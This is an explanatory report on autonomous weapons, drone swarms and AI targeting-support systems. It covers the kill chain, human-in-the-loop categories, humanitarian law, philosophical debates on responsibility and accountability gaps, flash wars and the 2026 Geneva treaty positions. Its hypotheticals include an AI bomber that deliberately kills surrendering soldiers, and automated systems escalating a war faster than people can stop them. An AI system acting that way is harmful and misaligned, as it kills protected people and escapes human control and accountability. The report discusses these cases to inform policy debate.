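# Accountability gaps and flash-war risks in autonomous weapons, drone swarms and ISR systems

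## What autonomous weapons, drone swarms and ISR systems do

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The person who activates it chooses the area, the period and the kind of object that will trigger an attack, but does not know which object it will hit or exactly when. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, many of them for shooting down incoming missiles. The current dispute is about their spread to other targets and places, including places where civilians live, and their possible use in very large numbers.

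In a drone swarm, many drones exchange data and divide the work among themselves, so a person directs the group rather than each drone. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) covers the sensors, data and analysis used to find and track possible targets. ISR data once went only to human analysts. It now also goes to decision-support systems, which are software that ranks or proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. The best known are Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Maven.

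States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its members decide by consensus. Delegates at the talks in Geneva call the weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The Turkish channel Anews reported that in November 2026 the treaty's Review Conference gave a group of government experts two more years to work on a text and left open whether it will be binding.

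### One attack, six steps

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps apply to targets that appear after the day's orders have gone out, when a crew may have only minutes to act. An ordinary day of air missions usually takes three to four days to prepare. Much of this is ISR work, and the Air Force says that targeting and assessment account for most of a joint force's intelligence collection.

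The chain from sighting a target to striking it can take about an hour. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, somebody supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 there was a large crater at the target. American soldiers captured Saddam alive that December. The Air Force warns that a shorter decision carries more risk, because staff have less time to coordinate and choose a suitable weapon.

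In a hypothetical attack, a remotely piloted drone targets a truck that carries a rocket launcher and has stopped at the edge of a town. To find it, commanders first tell the crews which areas to watch and what matters most, and then someone watching the drone's video notices the truck. Software may point the camera or highlight movement. To fix it, analysts turn more sensors on the truck, confirm that it carries a launcher, and work out its exact position and how long it is likely to stay. The crew then tracks it, perhaps with software holding the camera on the vehicle. If they lose sight of it, they have to fix it again and possibly find it again.

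The target step can take the longest. Staff check whether the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot) and the no-strike list allow an attack on the truck. They also estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and get approval. In the engage step, someone confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order. The operator has to receive and understand it before firing. Guidance software then steers the missile. Finally, people assess the footage to see whether the launcher is gone and decide whether to strike again.

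Commanders can pass the authority to approve a strike up or down the chain of command. The U.S. Air Force wants it held at the command post with the best information about the situation. Aircrews sometimes hold it, and for certain sensitive targets it is held above the joint force commander. An armed drone also compresses the steps, because it can both find and attack the truck. Even so, someone looked at this truck and approved this strike, and an investigator can later ask who it was.

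With a decision-support system behind the same drone, software searches many video feeds, satellite images and intercepted signals at once and flags the truck as a probable launcher. That completes most of the find step and part of the fix step. The software can also hand the track from one sensor to the next. For the target step, it can rank the launcher against other candidates, suggest an aircraft and a munition, and draft the estimate of civilian harm. A person still approves the strike and a person still fires, but the one who approves now sees a finished proposal, perhaps one of hundreds that day, and may never have seen the raw video. The Pentagon announced new tools for this kind of work in June 2026. It promised to shorten the time between intelligence and a commander's options and said the system would not select or attack targets on its own, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El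 Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg News report.

With an autonomous weapon, people do most of their work before launch. One example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target with its warhead. A commander chooses the area, the hours and a target profile, which is a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of launcher. When something below matches the profile, the munition carries out the find, fix, track and engage steps itself, perhaps within seconds. Nobody performs the target step for that particular vehicle, so the legal check, the estimate of civilian harm and the approval must cover in advance every vehicle that might match. Assessing the result takes another sensor because the munition destroys its own camera on impact.

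### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in the last steps of the targeting chain. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches the weapon and can stop attacks it has begun by itself. When humans are out of the loop, nobody is watching, or nobody can step in after the weapon is activated.

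The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, makes roughly the same distinctions in different terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but operators can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Supervised weapons therefore count as autonomous, so an official who responds to criticism by citing a human on the loop has not denied that the weapon is autonomous.

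Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends largely on the word "selected". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, so a missile sent against it is semi-autonomous. A missile that searches for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person chose the model, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

How much a human supervisor can do depends on how much time they have. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave a naval example in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, and the crew of an American warship can switch on an automated mode built for threats that arrive too fast for people to respond. A sailor on the loop can turn such a system off but does not have time to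 judge each shot.

Senior American officers often say that they want humans in the loop, but Scharre points out that this is not official policy. The directive sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another copy of the Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and that the revised version describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that leaves open which decisions are critical. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, as Formosa Deportiva reported, so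 the 2023 definitions may not last.

### Autonomy is a matter of function

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one whose sensor readings, after a person activates it, trigger an attack on whatever fits a general profile. It need not look like a robot or use AI. A landmine qualifies because a footstep sets it off without anyone making a decision at that moment. The close-in guns that ships use to shoot down missiles also qualify, as do certain loitering munitions. A drone does not qualify if it uses AI only to navigate or to keep its aim on a target its pilot has picked.

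Under this definition, most current use is fairly cautious. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. Armies laid them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led states to restrict them and many states to later ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC fears that similar harm could occur as armed forces build swarms, use AI in targeting and use loitering munitions offensively.

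Not everyone defines autonomous weapons as the ICRC does. The American directive excludes mines. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the standard definition groups together weapons with very little in common and, read loosely, would include a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. Stricter definitions also have problems. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The definition that the Geneva experts agreed on in 2026 is close to the American one but adds a capacity to cause loss of life. An official who says that no army has autonomous weapons and a campaigner who says that armies have had them for forty years may therefore agree on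 the facts and differ only in their definitions.

### What an attacker must do under the law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any others. Three of its duties come up repeatedly.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over, but may just as easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Military submarines are much harder to confuse with merchant ships than these trucks are with each other. People are the hardest to distinguish, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look to a sensor like one about to raise it.

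The duty of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Flattening a full apartment block to destroy one rocket launcher would be excessive on almost any view, while destroying the same launcher in an empty field would not be. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon hours before it strikes may not know which of these situations it will encounter.

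Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. If a launcher stands beside a busy market and will still be there at night, the commander should wait until night to attack.

All three duties fall on people, since a machine cannot owe a legal duty. The ICRC therefore concludes that, because no one chooses the target at the moment of the strike, commanders must assess every strike the weapon could make when they activate it. This assessment must cover the whole area and period of operation, including changes they could reasonably foresee, which is only possible if they tightly limit the area, the period and the types of target. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" with such a weapon begins, and a lawyer who thinks it begins with the strike could reach a different conclusion.

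### Two gaps and a flash war

Writers on autonomous weapons often treat responsibility gaps and accountability gaps as the same problem. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which no one is morally to blame, because no one had enough knowledge or control. An accountability gap is a wrongful harm for which, in practice, nobody can make any person or state face punishment, pay compensation or give an explanation.

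A gap in blame and a gap in accountability can each occur without the other. Suppose a loitering munition hits a bus. If the commander had tested it properly, kept it away from known roads and could not have foreseen the error, there may be no one to blame. The state can still close the accountability gap by paying the families and telling them what happened, though this doesn't make anyone blameworthy. Suppose instead that the commander knew buses could set it off and launched it anyway. The commander is then to blame, but if the government seals the records and no court can reach the commander, nobody answers for the deaths.

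A flash war is fighting that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Scharre compares it to stock market flash crashes, in which trading algorithms act within milliseconds, but adds that an exchange can halt trading, while nobody can halt a war in the same way.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

Tens of thousands of drones fly over the front in Ukraine, and the American magazine Mother Jones reported after the Geneva conference that AI takes control of many of them for the last 500 metres of the approach. Scharre does not regard such masses of drones as a swarm, because people steer most of them and the drones do not cooperate. Mother Jones also reported that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. The magazine cites a UN report of November 2026 that attributes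 more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of the year to drone strikes, some of them by semi-autonomous drones. It adds that the Pentagon is using AI-powered weapons and tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude in the American and Israeli war against Iran.

None of these reports is clear evidence that an autonomous weapon chose its own target. A Ukrainian or Russian drone is semi-autonomous if a pilot picks the vehicle and software only steers the last 500 metres, but not if the software can switch to another vehicle on the way. The 500-metre figure does not show which is the case. The Israeli figure is about finding targets, and the Sudanese figure includes drones of every kind.

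The older defensive systems are much better documented, including their failures. Scharre, for example, mentions cases in 2003 in which the Patriot air defence system hit friendly forces. The most cited case of offensive use is Libya in 2020, and it rests on a few lines by a UN panel of experts, quoted in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The panel reported that combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons' users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The passage is good evidence that someone took weapons with this capability to a war, but because of the "or", it does not establish that one of them selected and struck a person by itself.

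Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Many weapons have both a supervised and an autonomous mode, and the wreckage looks the same in either case. The evidence is in software settings, logs and orders, which the attacking force keeps secret. Even the general rules can be hard to obtain. According to NDTV, the most recent publicly available US joint targeting doctrine is the 2018 version. Without this information, the available accounts come from interested parties, such as manufacturers with a reason to advertise autonomy and accused governments with a reason to stress that an officer approved the strike.

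Governments, lawyers and strategists hold roughly three views, all based on this thin record. The ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and, by the coalition's count, more than 95 states at the Geneva conference want new binding law. One of the main arguments for it is that otherwise no one will be accountable for unlawful harm. Defenders of the existing rules reply that IHL already covers these weapons and that commanders are already accountable for what they launch. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate anything binding. Others start from Scharre's worry and see the greatest danger in machines reacting to machines, which could happen even if every strike were lawful.

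Much of the dispute is about questions that evidence can help answer. These include whether a court can hold anyone liable for an autonomous attack, whether people who approve machine-generated targets really make the decision, whether a commander can foresee and limit what a swarm will do, and whether automated forces escalate when they meet. If the answers call for new rules, the next questions are whether the Geneva text would supply them and whether rival states could follow them and check on each other.

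## The case for new binding law: harm for which no one answers

When an artillery shell kills the wrong people, an investigator can usually find out who aimed the gun and what they knew. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons fear that investigators will no longer be able to do this, or will find that nobody knew enough to deserve blame. Their case grew out of a philosophical argument about learning machines in general, which predates the Geneva talks and whose examples were mostly lifts and robot pets.

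### Blame needs knowledge and control

Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that people are to blame for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is easy to see who meets these conditions. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and whoever operates it on those terms takes over control and responsibility. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame because nobody expects a candle to explode.

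One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns to choose its route from records of the ground it has crossed. Each record contains a video image of a stretch of ground and an estimate of how hard it was to cross. The rover drives into a hole, but the operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the rover's route depended on data it had collected on Mars. Matthias concludes that neither of them had enough control to deserve blame.

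Programmers lose this control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect it and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers can only run test cases and observe the output. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error. If it keeps learning in use, it will also make errors in use, and its behaviour will drift from what the engineers tested. For Matthias, good statistics do not solve this problem, because knowing that 97 per cent of a company's lifts run close to their best does not settle who is responsible for the one that strands a passenger.

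He mentioned missile targeting systems only in passing and did not call for a ban on anything. He thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find another way to deal with the gap. His argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after launch. It is weaker if an army trains the software, freezes it and tests that exact version, although the engineers still cannot read what the network has learned. His point about learning does not apply to a landmine or to a naval gun that follows fixed rules, both of which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons.

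### From a gap in blame to a reason not to use the weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues from this gap against using such weapons. He begins with the just war principle that someone must be responsible for the deaths a war causes, especially civilian deaths. He then imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system identified the soldiers correctly and bombed them for a reason, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, so the attack was not a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who could be tried in this case.

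The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. A system that is autonomous in a strong sense can also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow rejects holding a commander responsible for the actions of a weapon that really chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence what such a weapon does but don't determine it, so the more autonomous the weapon is, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for a decision the officer did not control. Sparrow does accept that commanders are responsible for weapons that are merely unreliable, just as armies already hold an officer who orders long-range artillery fire responsible for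 shells that land off target.

That leaves the machine. Damaging it or switching it off would count as punishment only if it could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it later proved innocent. Sparrow does not believe machines will ever reach this point. If one did, it would be a moral person, and its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it to fight in a soldier's place.

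Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not answerable for what they do. The commander does not control the child's actions, and the child does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Unpredictability is not the main problem, since a child sent to assassinate someone may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expects autonomous weapons to fall between a tool and a moral agent in the same way. An army could hold the commander responsible for whatever happens, but it would then risk punishing someone for events outside their control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

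Sparrow limits the argument in two ways that campaigners seldom repeat. He accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody is to blame, and says a weapon violates his principle only if it *typically* makes it impossible to find a responsible person, as he thinks anti-personnel mines do. He also grants that the weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His imagined bomber has something like beliefs, desires and values of its own, unlike a loitering munition that dives at anything with the heat signature of a tank.

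Sparrow's argument about human approval, though, applies to more than autonomous weapons. The manager of an American army robotics programme assured him that a person would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow expected this safeguard to fail, because combat would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the radio links. Even if it held, he saw a problem, which he illustrated with a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that software has marked as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves for deciding to fire. An officer who approves targets from a decision-support system is in much the same position, and a treaty limited to weapons that attack without such approval would not cover that officer's case.

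### Many hands, and more than one kind of gap

Sparrow considers each possible culprit separately, but many people help develop, test and use a real weapon. Suppose a munition hits a bus. One company trained the recognition software, and another supplied the training images, which included too few buses. An army laboratory tested the weapon only in open country. The operator drew the search area slightly too large, and the commander relied on a summary of the test results. Each made a small mistake that somebody else might have caught, and each can blame the others.

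Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is easy to confuse with Matthias's responsibility gap. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, separates the two. In the problem of many hands, the group has done wrong, even if it seems unfair to blame any one member for all of it, whereas in a responsibility gap there is no wrongdoer. Sharing responsibility among more people also does not in itself reduce how much each is to blame. A long supply chain therefore does not create a responsibility gap, but it can easily create an accountability gap, because a prosecutor needs a particular defendant and the evidence is scattered among several companies and offices.

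Oimann also separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer programs a weapon to hit civilians, or a commander sends a properly working weapon on an unlawful attack, someone has used a tool to commit a crime, and there is no gap. In the hard cases, the weapon does harm although nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. Writers disagree about whether these cases leave a gap, largely because some compare the weapon to a conventional one and hold its users fully responsible, while others compare it to a soldier with some discretion and do not. Oimann thinks autonomous weapons are more than tools, but she does not treat them as moral agents, because their original software and hardware still limit what they can do.

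Many proposed remedies address only part of the problem. Better logs can show which component caused a death, but that does not establish who deserves blame for it. A state could close what Oimann, following other writers, calls a remedial gap by promising to compensate victims whoever was at fault. That would still leave what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person exists.

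Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain to citizens what their system did, which can happen even when a culprit is known. The gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs, because the engineers and officers who ought to prevent it may not see that as their job. Legislators can do most about this last gap, because they can impose duties to test and train without first settling who would deserve blame.

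### Why a missing culprit matters

Sparrow's practical worry is that punishment cannot deter war crimes if nobody can identify and prosecute the people responsible. He expects disastrous effects on how armies fight. In a hard case, everyone had already taken proper care, so the threat of punishment could not have helped. The worry is more convincing where a commander was careless but no one can prove what the commander knew about the software. An officer who expects to escape punishment by pleading ignorance has less reason to insist on tests or to refuse a launch.

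He also thinks that grieving relatives have a claim to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Compensation does not meet this claim, because a government can pay a family without telling it anything.

His other reason is respect for the dead, including enemy soldiers. He argues that whoever takes an enemy's life should at least accept responsibility for the decision, and that an army in which no one does so treats its enemies "like vermin". The objection applies to lawful killings as well as mistakes, so more accurate sensors would not resolve it. An ICRC expert made a related point, that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

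In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC president Spoljaric warned of a world in which accountability is "increasingly elusive" because responsibility for errors and breaches becomes harder to establish. Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva experts in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. Matthias makes control a condition of blame, and the campaign turns that condition into a demand that states require control.

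### What supporters asked for in 2026

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains the most exact proposal. The ICRC wants states to keep the draft's ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It would also ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would rule out attacks on a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, which is a lawful target only while they are using it. A weapon launched during that time might strike after the civilians are back on board.

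The ICRC defends the ban on autonomous weapons that target people by arguing that it is difficult to picture realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt these weapons, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them. These arguments don't assume that no one can be blamed for the harm, so someone who thinks Sparrow is wrong about commanders could still accept the whole proposal.

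Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to Anews's *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Shortly before the Review Conference, the coalition joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol on these lines. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had called anything less than treaty negotiations unacceptable and pointed to another way to start them. Under Article 8 of the CCW, states can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the members (at least 65) agree, they hold a negotiating conference that any state may join.

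Guterres's call for a ban appears to leave some autonomous weapons lawful. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes him as saying in July that machines taking a life "without human control and judgement" are morally repugnant and that international law must ban them, which limits the ban to machines that lack such control. In his message to the Review Conference, which Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported, he asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and restrictions make sense only if some of the weapons remain lawful.

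The Holy See goes furthest. In a statement to the United Nations, the Holy See Mission (2025) backed a binding instrument "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapon systems", without distinguishing those that target people from the rest. Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI* reports that it also wants an immediate moratorium on developing or using them, arguing that they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It renewed that call in February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

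These differences would matter to an army with a munition that seeks out and attacks enemy radars. The ICRC would allow it if its users could anticipate and limit its effects, and Stop Killer Robots would allow it under meaningful human control. The Holy See's moratorium, taken literally, would halt it at once. All three would forbid the munition if its makers reprogrammed it to seek out and attack soldiers.

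Supporters also agree that the law should come early. The ICRC (2026) points to blinding laser weapons, which states banned under the CCW before their use became widespread. In their first joint appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

### Where the argument could fail

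The argument that a treaty is needed because no one is to blame assumes, among other things, that blame requires foreseeing the particular harm. But someone who lets a lion loose in a street is plainly to blame when it bites, even though they could not know whom it would bite. If launching an unpredictable weapon is like that, the commander is responsible precisely because nobody could predict what the weapon would do. Oimann lists Johannes Himmelreich among several philosophers who look to the military hierarchy to solve at least part of the problem.

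Sparrow's principle also requires the hard cases to be typical of the weapon. Investigators with access to logs and test records could check this by counting how many of the strikes that went wrong involved no carelessness by anyone. Supporters also need to show that the result is worse than with human troops, because Patrick Taylor Smith, another philosopher in Oimann's survey, argues that deaths for which nobody answers are already routine in war.

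Another claim is that payment and an explanation from the state are not enough. Danaher supports this with evidence that people tend to look for someone to punish when something terrible happens. That psychological tendency does not prove that justice requires a culprit for every wrongful death. Human Rights Watch's report *Mind the Gap* defends a separate, legal claim that courts cannot hold the people involved legally responsible.

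Finally, a treaty has to improve matters. A ban can make some hard cases easy to prosecute, although it does not create a court or bind states that stay out. Under present law, a prosecutor may have to prove what a commander knew about how a weapon would behave hours after launch. If the law forbade launching autonomous weapons against people at all, and states made breaches a crime, the prosecutor would mainly have to prove that the commander knew what kind of weapon it was and launched it anyway. This argument does not depend on Sparrow's premise that commanders are blameless, and it would hold even if most of the gaps turned out to be problems of proof.

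## The case that existing law and command are enough

Defenders of the existing rules argue that the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can be held responsible for the harm it does, because that officer chose to send it knowing that it would pick its own targets. Armies already punish officers for harm they did not intend, so defenders see no need for a new kind of law. They also argue that machines may comply with the law better than frightened soldiers do, that armies cannot survive modern attacks without autonomy, and that political decisions, rather than machines, widen wars. These claims do not depend on each other, and some are much better supported than others.

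### Control over the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them. Those who see a responsibility gap here say the drone made the decision, so the commander had no control over it and cannot be responsible.

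Himmelreich replies that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without the order. Someone who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time controls that bombing. Someone who sends a weapon to patrol a large region does not control the bombing of any particular target, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led the weapon to bomb something else, or nothing. But this commander still controls whether the weapon goes out and may bomb some targets, since without the order it would bomb nobody. Himmelreich thinks this control over the risk of harm is enough to meet the condition that responsibility requires control.

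Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but nobody would call the killer blameless. Because the killer has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander meant well and may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk.

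This solution requires Himmelreich to give up the natural thought that the commander is responsible for this particular bombing, since the commander did not control it. Instead, the commander is responsible for sending the drone when it might bomb the wrong people.

Supporters of a treaty can object that this answers a different question. Matthias and Sparrow asked who is to blame, while Himmelreich mostly means that the commander is answerable and owes the victims an explanation, perhaps even an apology. He grants that control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and leaves open when the commander is also blameworthy. If the commander tested the drone, chose the region carefully and took a risk that any reasonable officer would have taken, Himmelreich's argument identifies who should explain the harm but gives no grounds for punishing anyone. The objection is right to that extent,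 but it does not support the simpler claim that nobody had control over anything that mattered.

The other traditional condition for blame is knowledge. Himmelreich argues that any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and that tests will show roughly how often. This is convincing for familiar errors but less so for a failure that no test revealed. His argument also applies only to commanders who have a real choice about using the weapon. A captain whose ship may sink without its automatic guns has much less choice.

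### Shared blame and tolerable risk

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke answers Sparrow by pointing out that armies already divide responsibility for a soldier's actions among the soldier and the people who command, equip and direct that soldier. He thinks they can do the same for autonomous weapons.

Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, makes a similar argument from a real crime. In Iraq, the American private Steven Green and three other soldiers left their checkpoint to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record so that he could enlist, and he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman holds Green fully to blame but also blames the leaders who left him in the field despite overwhelming evidence that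 he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. A commander who uses a weapon with an equally alarming test record would be to blame in the same way.

Schieman denies that putting a machine in Green's place would leave a share of the blame that nobody bears. He regards the machine as a sophisticated tool, so all of the responsibility falls on people, who need more foresight and competence than before. This works when there were warning signs, as there were with Green, but it leaves no one to blame when everyone looked for warning signs and found none.

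Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that no one may be to blame for some deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they argue that the more important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Engineers design a bridge to withstand a flood of a certain size. If a much larger flood destroys it, there may be no one to blame, but nobody concludes that building bridges is wrong. People are to blame if they set the standard too low or fail to meet it.

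Unlike people who cross a bridge, who benefit from it and can press their government for a safer one, a family living near the front gets no benefit from the enemy's drones and has no say in their error rate. But the family is also at risk from the enemy's artillery and would have reason to prefer a drone that was less likely to kill them, which weakens this objection. The argument from tolerable risk can therefore succeed, but only for weapons with a known error rate in conditions like those of the war. Simpson and Müller also conclude that there is a public responsibility to regulate how such weapons are designed and made, so their argument supports using some autonomous weapons but doesn't show that the present rules are sufficient.

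### Accepting liability in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument. They agree that someone must be held responsible for every act in war and that neither the programmers nor the machine can be, and they do not endorse using truly autonomous robots. They propose that a general or a president could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever the robots do.

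The signature makes the officer responsible for the killing even if the officer did not cause it. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for the crew's mistakes as part of the job. They also expect it to make officers careful, because an officer who doubts that the robots will work as they should has a strong reason not to sign. If nobody signs, the army should not deploy them.

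Champagne and Tonkens distinguish this arrangement from scapegoating, which it resembles. They argue that scapegoating is unfair because others pick the victim arbitrarily, whereas this officer gives informed consent in exchange for the prestige of high office. If superiors force the officer to sign, the superiors become liable instead. Champagne and Tonkens also answer the cynical objection that the army will simply find another volunteer after each massacre. They reply that people learn from disasters, and that the alternative may be to use the robots with nobody responsible.

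Consent makes the punishment less unfair, but the officer is still not guilty. If a woman volunteers to serve her brother's prison sentence, he is still the one who committed the crime. Champagne and Tonkens reject the assumption behind this comparison, that blame requires having helped to cause the act, but they give little reason beyond the usefulness of doing so. Their scheme could close an accountability gap, because the families would know whom to pursue. It does not solve the responsibility gap, and the scapegoat objection largely succeeds.

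The scheme would also need a court willing to hold a president or a senior general to what they signed. An army that adopted it would add a rule to its present law, even if the rule resembles what navies already expect of captains.

### Gaps as choices

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US Defense Department study centre, Filler (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not from the technology. Fear and poor memory have always made human decisions in battle hard to reconstruct. Software can record the information it used and the options it rejected. These records do not make anyone accountable by themselves, but they give investigators evidence against the commander.

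Filler compares a commander who delegates an attack to a machine to a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy removes the captain from command even though she was not on the bridge, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. Similarly, the commander exercises control before the attack, through testing, mission limits and the decision to authorise it. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it, and that nobody may lawfully use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting where it will operate.

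Perhaps the best legal argument for the existing rules is that international humanitarian law already forbids commanders to launch weapons whose behavior they cannot foresee, so a treaty banning unpredictable weapons would only repeat the prohibition. But removing a commander who launches one anyway is a much lighter penalty than a criminal conviction, and whether a court could convict that commander depends on criminal law.

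Filler's own account contains a stronger reply. He warns that AI can work as a "moral car wash", in which leaders feel that a technical process authorised the killing, not them. Senior leaders can plead ignorance or lack of control, which shifts the blame down to operators. If institutions create these gaps by choice and their leaders benefit, it is hard to see why they would close them without outside pressure. Filler relies on education, professional discipline and better design. He shows that armies could avoid accountability gaps, but not that they will, and a supporter of new law could accept his whole diagnosis.

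### Whether machines would obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, goes beyond the question of who is to blame. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that robots could one day follow the law of war better than human soldiers do. Soldiers kill unlawfully out of fear, anger, exhaustion and revenge, and Green's case is an extreme example. A robot would not seek revenge, and because it need not shoot first to save itself, it could wait until it is surer of what it sees.

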